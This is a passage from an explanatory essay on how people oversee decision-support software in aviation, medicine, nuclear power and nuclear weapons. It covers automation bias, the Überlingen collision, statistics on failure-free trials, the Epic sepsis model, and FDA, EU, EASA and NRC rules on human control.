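| Automatic | Also displayed a recommended route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one |

The researchers told pilots with the automatic version that they could accept the recommendation, keep the original route or develop their own.

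In the first case, a line of thunderstorms too high to fly over lay across the route. One pilot with the sketching version drew a route to the north and then one to the south. While drawing the southern route, he thought the storm might move further south than forecast, so he shifted the route. This route was much longer, so he chose the northern one. A pilot with the second version had also decided to go north. He asked the computer for a route, saw that it looked like the one he had in mind, checked it for bad weather and accepted it. Both pilots went north, but the first had compared two routes and considered how the forecast might be wrong.

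The planning program treated forecasts as certain, although every pilot knows that storms don't always move as predicted. Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that this weakness led the program to recommend a poor route. They wanted to see whether pilots who began with a recommendation on the screen would fail to use what they knew about storms.

The researchers' report for NASA, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, states that one of the three designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. That design was presumably the automatic version, since the third case was meant to expose its dangers. The researchers found no apparent relation between how well pilots did and how much or what kind of flying they had done.

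The groups were small, though. With ten pilots per version, "four times as many" probably means either four against one, which could easily be chance, or eight against two, which would be hard to explain that way. The pilots also thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers had evidence of how the recommendation affected their choices as well as what they chose.

Removing the recommendation would also have a drawback. In the second case, the researchers expected some pilots who drew their own routes to overlook headwinds to the south and choose a slower route. A possible compromise is to show the computer's route only after the pilot has sketched one, as the critiquing programs did with treatment plans, but this takes longer, which matters in an emergency.

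Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call keeping a person "in the loop" the typical safety valve for brittle software. It relies on the person to supply the knowledge the program lacks, and the third case tested whether pilots would do so when a recommendation was already in front of them. The planner dates from the early 1990s, so the fourfold difference can't be used to estimate how often a doctor would accept a language model's wrong diagnosis. A language model's fluent reasons could make a mistake more convincing or give an attentive expert more to check.

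### Good advice that nobody uses

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a program that is right, though not necessarily out of stubbornness. Woods treats an automatic monitor and its operator as two decision makers in series, with the operator acting on evidence from the monitor. How well they perform together depends on how readily the monitor raises an alarm and how busy the operator is.

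In an invented example, a monitor checks a plant 1,000 times, and there is a real fault during 10 of those checks. The operators have time to investigate 20 alarms and can't tell in advance which are real.

| Setting of the monitor | Faults that set off an alarm | False alarms | Faults the operators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 | 99 | About 2 |
| Strict | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Tested alone, the sensitive setting looks safer because it misses no faults, but busy operators find only about a quarter as many faults with it as with the less sensitive setting. Ten out of every eleven of its alarms are false, so operators have good reason to start ignoring them, and they then ignore the real ones as well.

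Woods thought that when users reject a program's advice, the cause is very often a fault in how the program works with them, such as taking control of the questioning. That is plausible for a doctor who has to type for an hour, but less convincing for someone who dislikes the idea of taking orders from a computer. Researchers can distinguish these two causes by showing experts identical advice and attributing it to a colleague in half the cases and to a computer in the rest. If the experts reject it more often when they think it came from a computer, the quality of the advice can't explain the difference.

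### Two orders over Überlingen

A different problem arises when a person gets advice from a machine and from another person at the same time. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried collision-avoidance systems, which exchange signals so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend.

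The controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the crew received a command to climb from their on-board system, but they followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their own system's command to descend. The two aircraft collided while both were descending, and all 71 people on board died.

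If both crews had followed their on-board systems, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. The Russian crew obeyed the controller instead, as pilots normally do. His screen did not show the on-board systems' instructions, so he could not know that his own contradicted one of them, and he repeated it.

The machine's instructions were already correct, so better calculations would not have prevented this. The crews needed a clear rule about whether to follow the machine or the controller. International rules now require pilots to follow the on-board system when the two conflict. For those few seconds the system's instructions take priority over the human expert's, the reverse of ordinary decision support, because there is no time to discuss which is right.

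### Extra work at the busiest moment

The Zurich controller was busiest when he most needed to notice something. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes this as a general pattern. As a situation becomes less routine, people have to gather more information, talk to more colleagues and follow more lines of thought. Any extra work a computer creates, such as finding the right screen or answering its prompts, tends to fall in the same few minutes.

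This makes a badly designed program hard to spot. It works well on ordinary days but fails in unusual cases, and investigators may then blame "pilot error". Because they know the outcome, they assume that information displayed somewhere in the room was obvious to the person who missed it.

The same work cites a field study of British air traffic control by Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, who asked what made the system so reliable. They concluded that the reliability came from the way controllers, assistants and chiefs worked together and stayed engaged with the traffic and with each other. The equipment could not explain it, because it failed regularly for several months of the study. Written procedures didn't cover every situation, and controllers made mistakes like anyone else. An observational study can't prove the conclusion, but it suggests that an automated tool that lets each controller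 work silently with a screen may also remove the conversations in which colleagues catch each other's mistakes.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

An expert must know the subject to catch a program's mistakes, and people keep that knowledge by using it. Woods asked how someone who mostly approves a machine's answers would acquire or keep such expertise.

The more accurate a program is, the less practice an expert gets at catching its errors. A doctor who reviews 1,000 diagnoses a year from a program that is 98% accurate will see about 20 wrong ones, or one every two and a half weeks, and she may never find out about some of them. Catching those errors is the one task that still depends on her, but she gets little of the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary. The FAA's plan for AERA would have put controllers in a similar position, leaving them the hardest problems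 without the daily practice of solving easier ones.

It is hard to measure how much skill experts lose by working with the program. Researchers could test them without it before they first use it and again a year later, but a worse second result might be due to harder cases, a heavier workload or changes in staff. A fairer test would give the program to some experts at random, withhold it from others, and then compare how both groups perform without it. Even if experts do lose skill, the program may still be worth using, because patients might be better off with a slightly less skilled doctor who nearly always has it available.

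People can also learn from a program while doing the reasoning themselves. Miller recalls learning a great deal of medicine in the seminars where Jack Myers's team discussed new disease profiles for INTERNIST-1. Preparing one profile took a volunteer, often a senior medical student, two to four weeks of full-time reading. QMR could generate imaginary patients for trainees to diagnose.

Woods reports that developers of commercial diagnostic systems sometimes resisted providing good explanations, because a technician who learned from these might leave and start a competing business.

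## How is such a tool shown to be reliable, and who must oversee it?

An expert who gets little practice at catching a program's mistakes is a weak safeguard, so the program must make very few. A hospital or control centre that wants to rely on such a program needs evidence of how often it fails, and someone with the time and means to step in when it does.

### How many clean trials are enough?

The simplest evidence is a run of trials without a failure. If a program fails in a proportion p of cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is:

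chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ

After a clean record, a high failure rate is hard to believe, because it would rarely produce such a record. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would do so less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ n

A builder who wants to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 cases therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. The approximation is too high for small n, so the first two rows of this table use the exact formula.

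| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

MYCIN missed no treatable organism in its ten meningitis cases, but a program that misses one in a quarter of patients could have got the same result by chance. CES, which simulates a reactor operator, had only three runs. Google's AMIE had a larger test of 100 conversations, and the physician watching never had to stop one. The true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%.

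A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. If the builders repair the program, strictly speaking they have to start counting again, because the repaired program is a different one.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and typical of real use. Project Bluebird's fast simulator could run 30,000 half-hour air traffic exercises in about three days, but if all of them were variations on the same three exercises, they would reveal little about a fourth kind of traffic. Trials can also miss rare cases. If one patient in 100,000 has a certain fatal disease, there is a 74% chance that 30,000 patients will include nobody with it. The trials would then not reveal that a program always misses the disease.

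### Independent barriers

Builders can reach a low failure rate with far fewer trials if a second check catches most of the program's mistakes. Suppose a program recommends a dangerous dose for 1 patient in 100, and a pharmacist overlooks 1 dangerous dose in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance that a patient gets a dangerous dose is:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

About 300 error-free trials of the program and 300 of the pharmacist would support these figures. Each of the pharmacist's trials must include a dangerous dose, because the trials test whether she catches it.

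This saving depends on the program and the pharmacist failing independently. If she sees the program's recommendation first and trusts it, an effect called automation bias, she may overlook 1 dangerous dose in 10, and the combined rate rises to 1 in 1,000. She may also calculate her own dose from the same wrong weight in the patient's record. A safety case that multiplies the two error rates therefore needs a rate for the pharmacist that was measured with the program's answer in front of her.

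Collision-avoidance systems on aircraft are a more independent barrier, because they do not rely on the controller's computer. A simple rule can also block a language model's errors. The model might read a referral letter and propose a drug, and a separate program would then block the drug if the patient has a recorded allergy to it.

### What an inspector can examine

An inspector can read the allergy rule and confirm that it applies to every prescription, which no number of error-free trials could prove. However, a rule can be clear and still be medically wrong. MYCIN had nearly 500 rules, so a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about two working weeks. Reading them one at a time would still miss many interactions, since 500 rules form almost 125,000 pairs.

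| What the inspector wants to know | Rule base | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it give this answer? | The engine can list the rules it applied | It can generate reasons, which may not match the computation |
| Where does this fact come from? | A named expert, guideline or set of records, if the builders noted it | Usually impossible to trace to one text, unless the model worked from a supplied document |
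| How can someone correct an error? | Change the rule and rerun the old cases | Retrain the model or change its instructions, then test it broadly |
| Will the same case get the same answer? | Normally yes | Often not, even from the same version |

Inspectors of a language model can ask for its exact version, the instructions its operator gave it, the documents it could consult, its test results and a log of every case. But these records mostly show how the model has behaved. Inspectors cannot use them to rule out a particular mistake, as they sometimes can by reading an expert system's rules, so a language model needs more trials and better safeguards.

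In shadow running, the program works on live cases without showing staff its answers. This suits diagnosis better than air traffic control, because a hospital can compare the program's diagnosis with the patient's eventual test results. A busy hospital could collect 30,000 such cases fairly quickly, and its doctors, unlike those in the AMIE study, would not see the program's suggestions first. The hospital would still need a separate trial to find out what doctors do with the program's answers.

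### The sepsis alarm in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose record systems many American hospitals use, supplied them with a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals could adopt it without seeing exactly how it worked.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. They found 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported.

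For every 1,000 stays, the model raised an alarm in about 181, and the patient had sepsis in only 22 of these. It missed another 44 patients with sepsis. Many of the correct alarms also added little, because doctors had already given antibiotics. Part of the difference from Epic's figures may come from how each side defined sepsis and when it started counting. Even so, a hospital that relied on those figures would have expected a much better alarm than it got.

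Epic has since revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures come from the earlier version, so they are little guide to how the current one performs. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also means that each hospital runs a slightly different model. A good result at one hospital is then weaker evidence that the model works at another, so each hospital's version needs its own test.

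### How a good program gets worse

A program can also become less accurate without anyone changing it. If resistant bacteria had spread at Stanford Hospital, MYCIN's figures for how well each drug worked there would have been wrong, and it would have kept recommending drugs that had become less effective. De Dombal's calculations for abdominal pain would also have become less accurate if one of the diseases had become more common.

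New equipment causes similar trouble. A laboratory analyser that reads slightly higher than the old one can put healthy patients' results over a threshold. An air traffic tool needs performance data for each new type of aircraft. In a reactor, new pump seals might leak at a different rate, which would make the limit in CES's knowledge base wrong.

A language model's training data ends at a certain date, so the model lacks later information unless someone supplies newer documents. The company behind a model may also replace it. AMIE's underlying model changed halfway through its study, so the study provides evidence from only about 50 conversations on each version.

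Monitoring after release can catch such changes, but slowly. Suppose a hospital checks 100 of a program's diagnoses each month and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The hospital will find about four errors a month instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. It needs to check roughly 400 cases, which takes four months, to have an 80% chance of recognising the change. By then, a program that makes 1,000 diagnoses a month will have made about 80 extra mistakes. Hospitals can shorten the delay by checking more cases, and by retesting the program whenever they change a laboratory machine or the supplier changes the model.

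### American medicine relies on a doctor with time to check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it helps to diagnose or treat disease, but Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a continuous heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, give recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them.

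Software that meets all four conditions is not a medical device, so its maker doesn't have to show the FDA that it works, and in effect the doctor reviews it instead.

This exemption does not cover advice on critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the FDA considers doctors unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. The agency adds that people are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions when they must act urgently.

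In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to programs that recommend just one option. If only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. It gave pairs of examples to show how far this goes:

| Device requirements not enforced | Still a focus of FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Recommending an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Doing the same, but also diagnosing the infection from spectroscopy data |
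| Predicting a patient's future risk of heart trouble | Predicting that risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommending a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommending one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

A modern MYCIN could be exempt from regulation as a device (first row, left). But it would probably count as a device when used for bacterial meningitis, the subject of its best-known test, because the disease can kill within hours. So would a sepsis alarm meant to prompt immediate treatment. A program that gives its recommendations to patients would too, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

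The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data they used and which information about the patient is missing. It also wants doctors to see how the program applied its logic to the patient, which is easy with an expert system but not with a language model. A doctor can still check whether a guideline the model cites supports its recommendation, and this is probably more useful than seeing the model's logic.

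Whether doctors will do so is less certain. The FDA bases its distinction on urgency, but some of the pilots studied by Layton and colleagues accepted a poor recommendation even though they did not have to react within seconds. A doctor with ten minutes per patient has time in principle to read a guideline, but has strong reasons not to.

The guidance is not legally binding, and the FDA replaced it twice in one month. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts complaints that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the law. The FDA issued the first replacement on 6 January without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA issued the second replacement on 29 January.

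The day after the first revision, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The version of 29 January still lists that document among existing policies, with a link to the international forum that wrote it. This could confuse a small developer looking for the expected standard of evidence.

In the United States, who pays when a patient is harmed depends mostly on state malpractice and product liability law. The more plausibly the tool's maker can argue that the doctor was able to review the advice, the easier it is to blame the doctor for following it.

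### European medicine, with later deadlines

The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under its 2017 medical device regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally belongs in at least the second-lowest risk class, so an outside body must assess it. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, recognise automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These provisions come closer than the FDA's to describing a supervisor who can intervene, though they set no minimum time for a decision.

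The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the regulation that delayed them, which came into force on 27 July 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, systems that are high-risk because of their use, including programs for emergency patient triage, have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product have until 2 August 2028. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* puts medical devices in this second group, whose original deadline was August 2027. Until the new deadline, the medical device rules continue to apply without the AI Act's high-risk rules.

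Telling supervisors about automation bias may not protect them from it. Hospitals could test supervisors by adding a few wrong recommendations to simulated cases and counting how many they catch.

European law is clearer than American law about the maker's liability. An EU directive counts software as a product, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove that the program was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link too difficult to prove, a court may presume it. The doctor or hospital may also be liable under national law.

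### Is the controller's role realistic?

In a paper for a regional conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It advised regulators to ask whether the human's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they leave to people:

| Level | What the system does | Comparable air traffic tool |
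|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | A program that sorts old incident reports |
| 1 | Helps a person obtain information or decide | URET, which warned of conflicts |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Hawk, if it instructed aircraft while a controller watched |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | AERA 3, which would have replaced sector controllers |

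The tools in the last column are illustrations and not EASA's own.

Level 2 seems the hardest to manage in practice, although it looks the safest in theory because a controller can overrule the program. If the program has turned one aircraft into the path of another, the controller must notice the mistake, work out a new plan and give the instruction within a few minutes, possibly after hours of watching the program get everything right. EASA therefore expects builders' designs to include alerts, training and recovery.

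The agency would also require more evidence for tools that pose greater risks. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is sensible for a program that drafts training exercises, because an instructor has time to check each one. A controller handling live traffic would have to redo most of the planning to verify every plan fully. Controllers would probably check less as they came to trust the tool, and the exemption from qualification would then no longer be justified.

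EASA asks for evidence covering abnormal and extreme cases, and for a way to detect falling performance after release. Both would help fill gaps left by the short tests of Hawk and Falcon.

Most of this is still preparation for rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which its consultation page links to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would put these specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's list of recent work in September 2026 did not include the second proposal.

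The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning while in use. This difference affects how much a count of trials without failures can show, because a program that keeps changing is no longer the one its builders tested. The roadmap also treats AI as a tool for which people remain responsible. Like EASA's paper, it is a plan, not a certification standard.

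EASA says regulators should ask who remains responsible under advanced automation, but it does not answer the question. Past accidents suggest that courts may hold people other than the operator responsible. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, of negligent homicide. The controller's working conditions were as much at issue as the instruction he gave.

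### Who may depart from a reactor's procedures?

In 1983, after Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, adopted a provision for accidents that the written rules don't fit. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would clearly do so. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. A sensible rule would give an advisory program no more authority than the written procedures and leave this decision with the senior operator.

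Crews need to have the authority and know they have it, as Roth and colleagues found when a safety system had to be started early. An operator who hesitates to depart from a printed procedure may hesitate even more to contradict a program that appears to have diagnosed the fault.

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI distinguishes programs that assist a human decision from those that decide under supervision or on their own. It prepares the agency to review such programs but does not set a standard for approving them. Like EASA's scale, the plan's scale runs from less to more machine autonomy, and it raises the same difficulty in the middle, where a person supervises the machine's decisions. In many accidents a reactor crew has more time than an air traffic controller, but the tube rupture runs showed that a supervisor can spend that time believing a wrong diagnosis.

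The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that sets reactor safety standards, puts the main responsibility for safety on the plant's operator, which cannot pass it on to a software company. In countries that have joined the Vienna Convention of 1963, accident victims also claim from the operator, even if a supplier made the mistake. This makes it easier for victims to get compensation, but it gives software suppliers less reason to find their own errors, so the operator has to demand evidence from them that the software is reliable.

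A program that diagnoses reactor faults could be tested on 30,000 simulated accidents, but those trials would only be as good as the simulator. Plants therefore rely heavily on independent barriers, such as automatic systems that shut the reactor down without waiting for the crew or a program to diagnose the fault.

### What "human control" over nuclear weapons covers

Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but these commitments cover different parts of the process. The first three rows below come from the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that quotes the earlier statements. The last row comes from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

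| Who | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 16 November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint political affirmation |
| France and the United Kingdom | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions by the state | Declared national policy |
| UN General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems, including any AI in them | Resolution, not legally binding |
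| US Senate Armed Services Committee, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Draft law |

The American and Chinese wording would allow a program to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. The French and British wording also covers the information used to make that decision. This is a much stronger commitment, because a president who sees only a program's summary can fully control the decision and still have no way to know that the summary is wrong.

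Militaries have good reasons to use AI for early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reject false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or recognise a faulty sensor. With either of these, Petrov might not have had to guess in 1983 whether a missile warning was real.

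Builders can test such software for false alarms on thousands of nights without an attack. They have no real nuclear attacks to count misses on, so they must use missile tests and simulations. Agahi also points out that detecting a launch is different from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which depends on political and military circumstances the program may not take into account.

The draft American law would ban AI from the nuclear launch decision but not from choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit AI from choosing those targets. For autonomous weapons and military AI in general, the committee wants operators to have monitoring data and a way to intervene or shut a system down. It also wants records of how systems select targets and a register of failures and near misses. These safeguards would be useful, but the Pentagon office that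 would test whether such systems work faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Congress had still not settled the final act in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands human control and oversight, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that all the nuclear-armed states opposed it or abstained. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against it, even though it had affirmed human control over nuclear use a year earlier. The American delegation also objected to a broader resolution on military AI, which it saw as a step towards centralised global control of the technology. That resolution passed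 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

Since then, most of the discussion has come from countries without nuclear weapons. At a conference on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 states called for nuclear arsenals to remain fully under human control, as ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports. The nuclear-armed states did not attend. *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian account of reporting by *The New York Times*, reports that no formal talks followed the American and Chinese statement. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders did not mention AI's role in nuclear weapons at their recent summit in Shenzhen.

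The joint statement and the resolution do not specify how much time a leader must have, which raw data someone must be able to see, or who would be held responsible for a launch based on a false warning. The EU's AI Act would not settle these questions because it exempts military systems, and neither would a product liability claim. A government could at least test whether its own human control works. In exercises, it could give some officers an AI assessment that contradicts the underlying sensor data, let them see both, and count how many notice the contradiction before the time for a decision runs out.
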